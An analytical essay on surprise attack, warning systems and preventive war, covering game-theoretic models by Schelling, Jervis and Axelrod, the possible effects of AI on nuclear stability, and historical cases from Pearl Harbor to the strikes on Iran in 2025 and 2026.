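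Leaders who wait when an attack is real may lose the forces they would have used to fight back, while leaders who strike at a false alarm start a war that nobody wanted. The economist Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents could end up attacking purely because each feared the other. The paper, which became a chapter of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), gives the example of an armed homeowner who meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but either might do so for fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same thing.

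### How sure must a state be?

In the simplest version, each side chooses to strike or wait without knowing the other's choice. Using Schelling's payoffs, converted into losses, neither side loses anything if both wait. A side that strikes while its rival waits loses 20, and the rival loses 60. If both strike, each loses 40.

Both sides do best if both wait, so only fear of being attacked can give either a reason to strike. Let q be the chance that one side thinks the other will strike. Its expected loss is 60q if it waits and 20(1 − q) + 40q, or 20 + 20q, if it strikes. These are equal when q is 0.5, so a side strikes if it thinks the chance of the other striking is above 50 percent.

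This threshold depends on the cost of two mistakes. A needless strike costs 20 more than peace. Waiting when the rival strikes costs 60 instead of 40, which is also 20 more. In general,

threshold = cost of a needless strike ÷ (cost of a needless strike + extra cost of waiting when the rival strikes).

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the critical risk. His formula leaves out the case in which both sides strike at once, which amounts to assuming that a state that decides to strike always strikes first. Under that assumption, the threshold here would fall to one in three. Leaders who are confident they can strike before a rival therefore need less evidence that the rival is about to attack.

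Warning raises the threshold because it reduces what a side loses by waiting. With enough notice, a state can get its bombers off the ground and launch its own attack before the rival's arrives, and both sides then lose 40. If it gets that much notice of three attacks in four, its average loss when the rival moves first falls from 60 to 45. It then loses only 5 more by waiting for the attack than by striking first, and the threshold rises to 80 percent. If it gets notice of every attack, the loss falls to 40, and it has no reason to strike first even if it is certain an attack is coming.

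The attacker's losses also depend on the rival's warning system. If the rival will detect three attacks in four, an attacker who attempts surprise loses 35 on average instead of 20.

| Who has warning of three attacks in four | Loss from striking a rival that waits | Loss from waiting when the rival strikes | Threshold for striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 20 | 60 | 50% |
| The rival only | 35 | 60 | 64% |
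| This side only | 20 | 45 | 80% |
| Both sides | 35 | 45 | 88% |

*One side's threshold in the example. If both sides strike, each loses 40.*

Schelling argued that a state can even gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. Suppose state C has a 60 percent chance of attacking through accident or madness, state R attacks only by calculation, and both know this. R strikes first if the chance of an attack by C is above 50 percent, so it strikes. C can foresee this and strikes deliberately, and each loses 40. If C had a warning system that never failed, R would gain nothing from surprise, and its threshold would rise to 67 percent. R would then wait, C would have no reason to attack deliberately, and average losses would fall to 36 for R and 12 for C.

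One side's fear of attack does not always increase the other's. If each side knows that the other has a 20 percent chance of attacking by accident, neither reaches its threshold for striking first. Both can see this, so neither has reason to fear anything more than an accident. If the known chance of an accidental attack by either side is above 50 percent, both attack. Schelling found no outcome between these two. Mutual suspicion adds to the basic risks only when they are already enough to make one side strike. Rivals that can see each other's risks clearly are therefore safer, provided that those risks are low.

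### How false alarms spread fear

Each side's fear adds to the other's when it changes how they respond to alarms. Operators may mistake a bomber for a seagull, or the reverse. With the same equipment, they can miss fewer attacks only by accepting more false alarms. A state that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has reason to act on weaker evidence too.

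In a simple model, each side starts with a 2 percent chance of attacking by mistake and adds half a percentage point for every point of risk it sees in the other. Each side's risk then settles at 4 percent. If each adds nine-tenths of a point instead, the risk settles at 20 percent. If each adds a full point, the risk keeps climbing.

An alarm is also more likely to be real in a crisis than on a quiet day. Suppose a sensor detects 95 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time when there is no attack. Leaders who thought an attack 1 percent likely before the alarm should think it about 49 percent likely afterward. If a crisis had already raised their estimate to 3 percent, the alarm should raise it to about 75 percent. A state willing to strike at 50 percent would then do so, but one that required 80 percent would wait for more evidence.

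Ellsberg worried about this combination of vulnerable forces and ambiguous alarms. A proposal at the time would have put slow-reacting American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. They would have done little to deter a Soviet surprise attack, which could have destroyed them on the ground. But they would have made an American first strike more damaging, so Soviet leaders would have had more to lose by waiting. Missiles on submarines could survive a Soviet first strike, so they deterred one without making an American first strike much more attractive.

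Both sides would gain if each agreed to demand more evidence before responding. In the symmetrical version of Schelling's model, they would do best with no warning systems at all, because a state without alarms cannot attack in response to a false alarm. This holds only if catching the rival by surprise is worth less than peace. An agreement to demand more evidence would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector could count radars but could not see how long a commander would wait to be sure. Schelling therefore thought the rivals might have to change their equipment, by improving alert systems on both sides and making their forces visibly unsuited to surprise attack.

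### Offense, defense and the four worlds

Weapons that one state buys for its own safety can make its neighbors less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that whether states can protect themselves without frightening others depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage (the offense-defense balance) and whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones (distinguishability).

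| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states and aggressors buy the same arms, and waiting is risky. | The dilemma remains, but states can afford to react slowly. |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | Aggression may pay, but an aggressor's purchases give warning. | Doubly stable. Aggressors reveal themselves and have little to gain. |

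*Jervis's four worlds.*

In this scheme, when offensive arms look different from defensive ones, a state gets strategic warning from what its rival builds, so it can delay its own buildup until it sees a threat. The offense-defense balance determines how much short tactical warning matters. Where defense is strong, a state with only ten minutes' notice may still stop the attack or survive it. In the strike-or-wait example, a strong defense would bring the loss from absorbing a first strike closer to 40.

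Jervis thought that in most periods of history, defense was stronger than attack but the weapons for each looked alike. He considered the nuclear case most dangerous when both sides relied on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles. They would be safest if both relied on submarines that neither could find and neither took limited nuclear war seriously.

### Can anyone measure the balance?

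One objection to the theory is that the offense-defense balance is hard to define. It can mean how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on offense, or whether it is better to attack or defend with existing forces. These measures may disagree. A nuclear power can destroy cities far more cheaply than anyone can defend them, but it gains little by striking first if its rival's missiles are safe at sea. An analyst can avoid some of this ambiguity by asking a narrower question about two particular states, such as how much of each side's force would survive a surprise attack. That question has at least a rough numerical answer and matters most in a crisis.

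A state's political commitments can also outweigh technology in its military plans. After the First World War, France had promised to protect allies in Eastern Europe, which it could do only by attacking Germany. It would have needed an offensive army even if defending had been much easier. Jervis used this case himself, so it limits the theory without refuting it.

A deeper objection is that leaders act on what they believe the balance between offense and defense to be. Before 1914, most European decision makers thought a quick offensive would win, but machine guns and trenches proved them wrong. If beliefs can be this wrong, the real balance may explain little about why wars begin. Leaders can also underestimate the advantage of striking first, and Jervis thought the 1950s would have been more dangerous if they had understood how vulnerable their bombers and missiles were.

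Defenders of the theory can reply that beliefs about the balance still predict behavior. In 1914 the same governments whose armies rushed to attack expected mines, submarines and coastal guns to favor the defender at sea, and their navies prepared to defend themselves. This comparison is good evidence because it holds the countries and the crisis constant. But anyone who uses the theory this way must find out what leaders believe, which can't be determined from a weapon's specifications. Leaders may also overrate surprise itself. *Backfire* (Helfstein, 2011) found that surprise attacks between 1950 and 1990 usually caught the target unprepared but rarely achieved their strategic aims.

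### What happens as investment in AI grows?

The effects of new kinds of weapons are especially hard to predict because armies learn to use them partly by trial and error. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, therefore looked at what happens when both sides acquire more of an existing capability. They argued that such growth often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

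In a ground war, small armies leave gaps along a border. As both armies grow, the attacker at first has more soldiers to send through the gaps, but eventually the defender has enough to fill them. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that the same could happen with drone swarms. Attackers could at first overwhelm the weak points of a target such as an aircraft carrier, until defensive swarms grew large enough to cover them.

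The pattern is easiest to calculate for software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find the same share of them independently. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If each finds 10 percent, the attacker has 9 usable flaws on average. That number rises to 25 when each finds half, then falls to 9 when each finds 90 percent and to zero when each finds them all.

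However, the defender's recovery may come very late. At 99 percent, the attacker still has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed, and one may be enough. The calculation also assumes that the defender repairs each flaw immediately and that software updates add no new ones. AI tools that find flaws may therefore favor attackers for a long time, even if Garfinkel and Dafoe are right about the eventual outcome.

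### Why a hidden advantage may stay hidden

A state that finds such a flaw must decide when to exploit it. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied this choice for broken codes, double agents, new weapons and other means of surprise. Using one risks revealing it, so a government must judge whether a more important occasion will come later.

A dice game with the same average winnings as Axelrod's shows the trade-off between stopping early and waiting for a better roll. Each roll costs $3.50, and after any roll the player may stop and collect $3 for each point on the die. A player who always stops after the first roll makes $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher makes $8.25, the highest average of any strategy. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because the rolls cost more than the prize.

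In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) extended this reasoning to computer attacks. They call the chance that an unused means of attack will still work next year its persistence, P. Its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner uses it now. If u is the share of years in which the stakes are high enough for the owner to use it, G is the average gain from each use and w is the discount factor, its value is

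uG ÷ [1 − wP + uw(P − S)].

The owner picks the minimum stakes for acting that make this value largest. With w and P both at 0.9 and S at 0.45, the owner should act at stakes of 3 or above if stakes of 1 to 6 are equally likely. But the largest events in world politics matter far more than ordinary ones. If the six possible stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner should wait for at least 16. If the weapon will remain usable indefinitely until it is used but is certain to stop working after one use, the owner should wait for 32.

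A long peace is therefore weak evidence that a rival has no hidden advantage. A state may think there is an even chance that its rival has a way into its command network. If six years pass without a serious dispute, that estimate should not change, because a patient rival would have done nothing whether or not it had access. The state should lower its estimate much only if the rival stays quiet during a major crisis, when tactical warning matters most.

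Axelrod also argued that leaders may be too confident of predicting an opponent just when the stakes are high, and that better observation may increase the potential for surprise. A plausible reason is that a government with good sensors comes to rely on them, so its rival has more to gain by feeding them false information when the stakes are high.

States have less reason to hold back a cyberweapon when the software flaw it relies on is likely to be discovered soon. Axelrod and Iliev pointed out that a growing market for unknown flaws makes it more likely that someone else will find a given flaw first. In their model, if using a weapon halves its chance of lasting the year, the lowest stakes that justify using it, on a scale of 1 to 6, fall from 4 when an unused weapon is certain to last the year to 1 when it has only a 10 percent chance. AI-driven searches for flaws should also lower this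 threshold, which would give governments reason to use cyberweapons early and in smaller disputes. A lack of attacks would then be somewhat better evidence that a rival has no usable cyberweapon, because fewer attackers would have reason to wait. In a crisis, though, an attack on a warning network could blind a state just as it was trying to decide whether missiles were on the way.

### Faster decisions and automated alarms

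Militaries want AI partly because it can act faster than an opponent. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how this speed could shorten the time for nuclear decisions even if no AI system controls a nuclear weapon. Leaders who fear losing a conventional war within hours may let local commanders launch nuclear weapons, or plan to launch them as soon as sensors report an attack. Both policies protect against sudden defeat, but they leave less time to discover that an alarm is false.

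AI can also give leaders more time to check a report of an attack. If a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and software cuts the analysis of sensor data from ten minutes to two, leaders gain eight minutes. The benefit depends on whether they use those minutes to check the report and on how far they trust the software.

Horowitz expects this trust to change over time. When a technology is new, users may think it works better than it does and stop looking for errors. After failures, they may distrust it even once it has become reliable. Ideally, users' confidence would match the system's performance, but this is hard to achieve with a system for detecting nuclear attacks. Its designers must train it largely on simulations because there is no large record of real attacks, and an enemy may try to deceive it.

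Leaders can misjudge an attack warning if they trust a sensor too much or too little. Suppose they put the chance of an attack at 1 percent before the sensor described earlier raises an alarm. If its false-alarm rate is 1 percent, the alarm should raise their estimate to about 49 percent. If they wrongly believe the rate is 0.1 percent, they will put the chance at about 91 percent and may strike. If the true rate is 0.1 percent but they believe it is 5 percent, they will put the chance at only about 16 percent when it is really about 91 percent, and may ignore a good warning.

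A state that is sure it can retaliate after an attack has time to question an alarm, so Horowitz expects states with more confidence in their retaliatory forces to take fewer dangerous risks with AI. The prediction is plausible, but Horowitz acknowledges there is too little evidence to test it. Militaries also have strong reasons to want nuclear systems that work and stay under their control. American policy in 2022 required humans to be involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a rule helps less if the human has only a few minutes and has learned to defer to the software.

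### Could AI make a disarming strike dependable?

The strongest incentive to strike first would come from a technology that could destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could retaliate. AI could combine data from drones, satellites and undersea sensors to search for mobile missile launchers and submarines. But the attacker must also send each launcher's position to a weapon and hit the launcher before it moves, across a whole country at almost the same moment. At sea, limited battery power and the difficulty of communicating underwater make continuous tracking even harder.

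In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that AI, from present systems to machines far more capable than humans, is unlikely to make such an attack dependable. Thousands of sensors, weapons and procedures would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody could fully test. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. It could also put missile submarines in inland lakes, beyond the reach of an enemy navy.

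Simple arithmetic supports Fearon. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, and the chances are independent, it has only about a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 percent, it still has nearly a 10 percent chance of missing at least one, and a single surviving weapon might destroy a city.

The independence assumption is the weak point because a cyberattack on a shared command system might disable many weapons at once. Fearon answers that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered. Cyberattacks could also discourage aggression, because a state that suspects hidden flaws in its own systems cannot be sure that a complex attack of its own will work.

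Fearon thinks near-perfect missile defense would not solve the attacker's problem either, because a nuclear state could smuggle weapons into its enemy's territory or deliver them by underwater drone. But Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike less likely to fail than it is now. A threatened state would then have reason to change its forces, and some of those changes could be dangerous. Fearon thinks a planned surprise attack is less likely than a war that grows out of mutual fear in a crisis.

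Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, two other contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stress that a leader who wrongly believes a rival will soon be able to disarm the country may still attack, whether to forestall a strike or to stop the rival's AI program. In the strike-or-wait example, a leader who expects to lose 45 by waiting has a threshold of 80 percent. If the leader comes to believe the loss would be 100, the threshold falls to 25 percent, even if the belief is false.

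Fear leads to a first strike only if leaders think that striking would limit the damage to their own state. If the rival's forces would survive, a state might lose 90 units by striking first, 95 in a simultaneous exchange and 100 by waiting and being attacked. Striking first would then make sense only if the chance of a rival attack were above about 95 percent, because it would reduce the state's losses very little. A rival's secure forces can therefore discourage a government from striking first even when it doubts that its own forces would survive an attack.

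A frightened government's alternatives to striking first depend on how much time it has. With several years, it can build more submarines or better-protected launchers. In a crisis, it may have to scatter its missiles, give local commanders authority to fire, or prepare to launch on the next alarm. These emergency steps make a disarming strike harder but a mistaken launch more likely. A rival that sees missiles leaving their bases may also conclude that an attack is about to begin.

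## What does the historical record show?

Unlike a theorist, who can choose the payoffs in a game, a historian has to work out what each government wanted, what it could see and how long it had to act. The best-documented cases fit parts of the theory well, but they include governments that ignored good warnings and one that attacked while inspectors were reporting that they had found nothing.

### Fear of weapons that nobody could see

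In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. American officials knew that their rival could build missiles able to reach the United States, but not how many it was building. U-2 spy planes began photographing the Soviet Union in 1956 but covered only a fraction of the country, and the flights stopped in May 1960 after Soviet air defenses shot one down. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about three years of deploying its first. Politicians called the expected Soviet lead the missile gap.

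The feared shift in power was large and only a few years away, yet the United States did not attack. It built more missiles and kept more bombers on alert. One reason, by Powell's rule of thumb, is that a nuclear war would have destroyed far more than the United States stood to lose from the shift. American leaders also had time to make their forces harder to destroy, which was worth doing however many missiles the Soviet Union had.

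Satellite photographs ended the scare. The first 12 attempts to recover film from the CIA's Corona satellites failed, according to the encyclopedia entry *Satellites, Spy*, and the first success came in August 1960. In June 1961, American intelligence still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. By September, after studying more film, it had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that satellites ended the lack of intelligence of the early Cold War.

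The photographs also exposed Soviet weakness. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior American defense official, announced that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. A year later Khrushchev was putting missiles in Cuba. Historians disagree about how much he was trying to make up for this weakness and how much he was trying to protect Cuba. If the first motive mattered much, the photographs contributed to the Cuban missile crisis, even though they had ended an earlier danger.

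In 2002 the American government again feared weapons it could not see. This time it went to war, invading Iraq the next year. United Nations inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before a four-day bombing campaign, and stayed away for almost four years. In October 2002, American intelligence judged with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its forbidden weapons programs, and thought it would probably have a nuclear weapon between 2007 and 2009. Inspectors returned in November and carried out more than 700 inspections for chemical, biological and missile programs alone. On March 7, 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. The invasion began on March 20. Afterward, an American-led search found no stockpiles of forbidden weapons and concluded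 that the nuclear program had ended in 1991.

Even by Washington's own estimates, Iraq was about four years from a bomb, so a lack of time does not explain the war. Debs and Monteiro's account, in which a state attacks on suspicion, fits better. But in their model a state becomes less suspicious when it looks and finds nothing, whereas months of inspections did little to reassure American leaders.

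One explanation is that those leaders didn't expect inspectors to find much. Suppose officials began 90 percent sure that Iraq had a hidden program and thought inspectors had a 30 percent chance of finding it. After inspectors found nothing, the officials should still have been about 86 percent sure. If they had thought the chance was 80 percent, they should have been only 64 percent sure. Inspections therefore reassure a rival only as far as the rival trusts them. Another explanation is that American leaders wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for other reasons, in which case no inspection result would have made much difference. Either could explain the war, and historians still argue over how much each mattered.

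Iraq had little to hide, so Hussein's resistance to inspections also needs explaining. Schram cites the fear that inspectors would record the location and extent of Iraq's other arms and that its enemies could use this information, and adds that the 1998 bombing may have taught Hussein to expect limited strikes in response to defiance, not an invasion. After his capture, Hussein told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the American response. Iraq therefore had reason to leave both Iran and the United States uncertain about its weapons.

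Montgomery and Mount's *Misestimation* (2014) reviewed American estimates of foreign nuclear programs and found that some programs were overestimated and others underestimated. In 1949, a few weeks before the first Soviet nuclear test, the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953. It underestimated Iraq's program before the 1991 Gulf War and overestimated it in 2002, partly because analysts who had missed a real program were determined not to miss another. Errors in both directions are harder to correct than a steady bias, because a government can't simply assume that its analysts always exaggerate.

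### Attacks that came in spite of warning

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 surprised the United States, but it followed an American naval buildup that was plainly visible. Congress had publicly voted for an enormous expansion of the Navy in 1940. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of American naval strength in late 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944, and an American oil embargo was already draining their reserves. Japan was the declining state of Powell's theory, and it had a reason to fight soon because it could clearly see the shift coming. The prospect of surprise made an early attack look more promising.

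The United States had strategic warning of war before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. Its codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages, and on November 27 the Navy sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning." But the message named the Philippines and Southeast Asia as likely targets, and naval intelligence had lost track of Japan's main aircraft carriers. On the morning of the attack, Army radar operators in Hawaii detected aircraft more than 130 miles away, nearly an hour before the first bombs fell. The officer who took their report assumed the planes were American bombers due from California. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter concluded in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) that officials had received relevant signals, which look obvious only in hindsight, but could not pick them out from the many misleading ones.

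Israel had a much better view of its enemies in October 1973, when its intelligence officers could watch Egyptian troops massing along the Suez Canal and Syrian tanks near the Golan Heights. But they believed that Egypt would not fight until it had weapons able to threaten Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt, so they took the Egyptian deployment for an exercise. Israel had also gone on alert that spring, at considerable expense, and no attack had come. Early on October 6, a well-placed Egyptian source told Israel that war would begin that day, and the attack came about ten hours later.

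Israel had ten hours of warning before the 1973 war, enough time to strike first but not to mobilize its reserves fully. The Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, asked to bomb Syria. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, largely because Israel would need American help and might not get it if it looked like the aggressor. By then Israel was almost certain that an attack was coming, which in the simplest version of Schelling's game would have been reason enough to strike. The game leaves out allies, and the risk of losing one can make striking first worse than being attacked first.

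In both cases the attackers relied on surprise, so better surveillance might discourage such attacks. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, tested this by comparing how often pairs of states became involved in high-casualty militarized disputes between 1950 and 2010, depending on whether one state, both or neither had reconnaissance satellites. Such disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the relationship was strongest when both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they argued that this is because satellites make surprise attacks, and therefore successful invasions, more difficult.

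This is the best statistical evidence that visibility favors peace, and it has the advantage of including pairs of states that never fought. But for most of the period, the states that owned satellites were rich and many had nuclear weapons. Such states have other reasons to avoid costly wars with each other, and a statistical model can adjust for these differences only as well as its data allow. The finding also concerns forces that satellites can photograph, and the images show much less about what a government intends to do with those forces.

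Russia's buildup around Ukraine was a public test of the argument. In April 2021, Russia held its largest maneuvers near the border since 2014 and left some of the forces in place. More stayed after another exercise in September. From November, American officials warned of a possible invasion, and satellite companies published pictures of the camps. During the buildup, Gartzke and Early wrote that exposure has led a growing share of aggressors to scale down or reconsider their plans, though it does not always stop aggression. Russia invaded on February 24, 2022.

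Ukraine had months of warning and made limited use of them. It did not mobilize, and many of its units were out of position when the attack began. About 200 national guard soldiers were defending Hostomel airport near Kyiv, although American officials had identified it as a likely target. Ukrainian leaders had expected a coup attempt, an assassination or an offensive in the east rather than a drive on the capital. They worried that mobilizing would cause the panic Russia wanted or give it a pretext to invade. President Volodymyr Zelensky later said that telling the public about the danger would have cost the country $7 billion a month. Ukraine also did not know how much help it would get. This uncertainty made it more cautious, whereas theories of mutual fear generally predict that a threatened state will escalate. But those theories describe rivals that can gain by striking first, and Ukraine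 was too weak to gain much that way.

The warning gave Western governments time to prepare sanctions and send some weapons. Once the fighting started, as Gartzke and Early pointed out, satellite pictures also helped Ukrainian soldiers see where Russia was preparing to strike. But the pictures did not make Russia expect to lose. The important hidden fact was Ukraine's ability to resist, which others missed too. The top American general reportedly told lawmakers that Kyiv might fall within 72 hours. The Russian government also underestimated its opponent in its 1904 war with Japan. A commitment problem may have contributed if Russian leaders feared that Ukraine would grow stronger with Western arms, but the records that could settle this are in Moscow.

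### When do states attack a weapons program?

A state that discovers a rival's nuclear program usually does not bomb it. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a state without nuclear weapons. Some of these attacks, such as the Allied raids on the heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, came during wars already under way, so they are not evidence that discovering a program starts a war.

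Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied when states attack other states' nuclear programs. They collected all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Including abandoned plans was sensible because completed attacks are too rare to support much statistical analysis. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two had a history of violent conflict, when the state with the program was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policies. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to deter attackers.

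In the main reported result, the coefficient for past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is fairly clearly positive but its size is uncertain. The coefficient is on the statistical model's scale, so it does not mean that conflict makes an attack 2.8 times as likely. A later team reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code on the same data and got the same numbers, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the finding on new cases.

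A reactor in a hostile country frightens a government more than the same reactor in a friendly one, and better surveillance of the reactor will not remove that fear. In the Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), Silverstone, a scholar of preventive war, argues more generally that governments have become good at observing a rival's capabilities but still find its intentions very hard to read. His main case is the Rhineland in March 1936, when Hitler openly moved troops into a part of Germany that the Versailles treaty had demilitarized. France was willing to push them out if Britain gave political support. British leaders could see the troops, but they refused because they did not know what Hitler would do later and thought an attack would guarantee the great war they wanted to avoid.

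The commitment problem applies to more than nuclear programs. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tested it on states in general. They estimated the shift in power that leaders could have expected from information available at the time, and found that war was more likely when the expected shift was larger, as the theory predicts. Their measure is still a researcher's forecast, which may differ from the government's own. In 1958, for example, American leaders were spending billions of dollars because they believed in a missile gap that a forecast based on later knowledge of Soviet missile production would not have shown.

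Silverstone surveyed preventive attacks from ancient Greece onward and found only two after which the attacker did not face renewed hostility or violence. These were Rome's destruction of Carthage and Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor, which both governments kept quiet about afterward. The survey is a reason not to assume that a successful raid solves the problem, but it is not a fair estimate of what attacks achieve, because states tend to make preventive attacks on bitter enemies they might well have fought again anyway.

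### Iran's shrinking warning time

Inspectors measured Iran's nuclear program for years before its rivals attacked it. Most of the measurements concern uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope U-235. Power reactors typically use uranium with less than 5 percent U-235, and weapons use about 90 percent. Nuclear analysts use "breakout time" to mean the time a state would need to produce enough enriched uranium gas for one bomb, as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* explains. Turning the gas into a working weapon takes additional time.

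| Date of estimate or period covered | Time Iran would have needed |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | 2 to 3 months |
| Under the 2015 agreement | At least 1 year |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week |
| May 2025 | Probably less than 1 week |

*American estimates of the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.*

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six major powers capped Iran's enriched uranium at 300 kilograms and limited the centrifuges it could use for enrichment. The goal was to keep Iran at least one year away from producing enough material for a nuclear weapon. A former American official, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (April 2026), wrote that the year was meant to leave time for an international response. In Chadefaux's terms, Iran traded away part of its potential strength, mainly in return for relief from sanctions.

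Models of preventive war usually focus on whether the rising state will keep its promises, but the United States was the first to leave this bargain, in May 2018. In July 2019, the IAEA began reporting that Iran was exceeding the agreed limits. American officials later said that even a full return to the agreement would not restore the one-year margin, because Iran's engineers had learned to run better centrifuges.

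During the same period, inspectors lost much of their ability to monitor Iran's nuclear program. In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring that the agreement required, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's cameras and other equipment. The IAEA reported in 2025 that inspectors had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and would not be able to reconstruct the record. They could still measure the declared uranium. The agency estimated that on June 13, 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms. Enriching this material to weapons grade would have taken little extra work.

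Breakout estimates also did not account for secret plants. According to the October edition of the Congressional Research Service report, the one-year figure assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although the American government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Neither the American government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of secret production.

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. In November 2026, the inspectors still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

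Bas and Coe's model, in which a rival waits until a program seems close to success, only partly fits the timing of the June attack. Iran was days from having enough weapons-grade uranium but much further from a bomb. An American official had estimated in 2022 that the remaining steps would take about a year, and in 2023 the top American general had said several months. An attack had also become less risky, because during 2024 Israel had damaged Iran's air defenses and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally on Israel's border. A shorter breakout time and a less risky strike both make an attack more attractive, and because they came together, their effects can't be separated in this case.

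The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. It also ended most inspections, so Iran's rivals could see less of the program than before. The agency withdrew its staff for safety, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. They agreed on new procedures in September, but Iran cancelled them in November. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in commercial satellite pictures of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It could not tell from the pictures whether the vehicles were moving uranium, clearing rubble or doing something else. The agency asked to look inside, and Iran replied that the site had come under illegal attack.

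| Question | What inspectors reported | What governments said |
|---|---|---|
| Did Iran have a weapons program in June 2025? | No information pointing to an organized one, but no assurance that all of Iran's nuclear work was peaceful | American intelligence: Iran was not building a weapon. Israel: Iran could have one within months |
| What happened to the uranium? | The agency could not give its current size, makeup or location | Iran: it was under the rubble, and there was no plan to recover it |
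| Was Iran enriching again in 2026? | The agency could not verify it either way | President Trump, February: Iran had restarted its program. The American intelligence chief, March: it had not resumed enrichment |

*Inspectors' findings and governments' statements about Iran.*

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, two days after talks in Geneva. On the eve of the attack, the IAEA reported that the loss of knowledge about the uranium needed urgent attention, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all enrichment*. This attack looks more like one made on suspicion than the first did, because nobody outside Iran could check what remained of the nuclear program. But it is a poor test of the theory, because the attackers' stated aims included changing the Iranian government, whose supreme leader they killed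 on the first day, and better inspections would not have met that aim.

In a June memorandum with the United States, Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. The ceasefire collapsed in July. That month, Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) described an American assessment that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's terms. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that the only inspections in the quarter before the November board meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The attacks probably lengthened the time Iran would need to make a bomb, but without access, inspectors cannot tell by how much.

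### Wars that never happened and programs nobody found

Well-known cases overrepresent failures of warning, because a war that warning helped prevent often leaves little to study. In July 1990, American satellites showed Iraqi divisions gathering near Kuwait. Many officials thought Iraq was bluffing, the United States sent no large force, and Iraq invaded. In October 1994, Iraqi divisions again moved toward Kuwait. The United States rushed troops to the region, and Iraq pulled back. The first episode is far better known, and the second is uncertain evidence that warning prevented a war, because Iraq may not have meant to invade.

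Buildups that a government never starts are even harder to count. Suppose there are 200 pairs of rivals, half with good surveillance and half with poor. Where surveillance is poor, 40 states start secret programs, and their rivals discover ten and attack five. Where it is good, only five states risk starting one, and their rivals discover all five and attack four.

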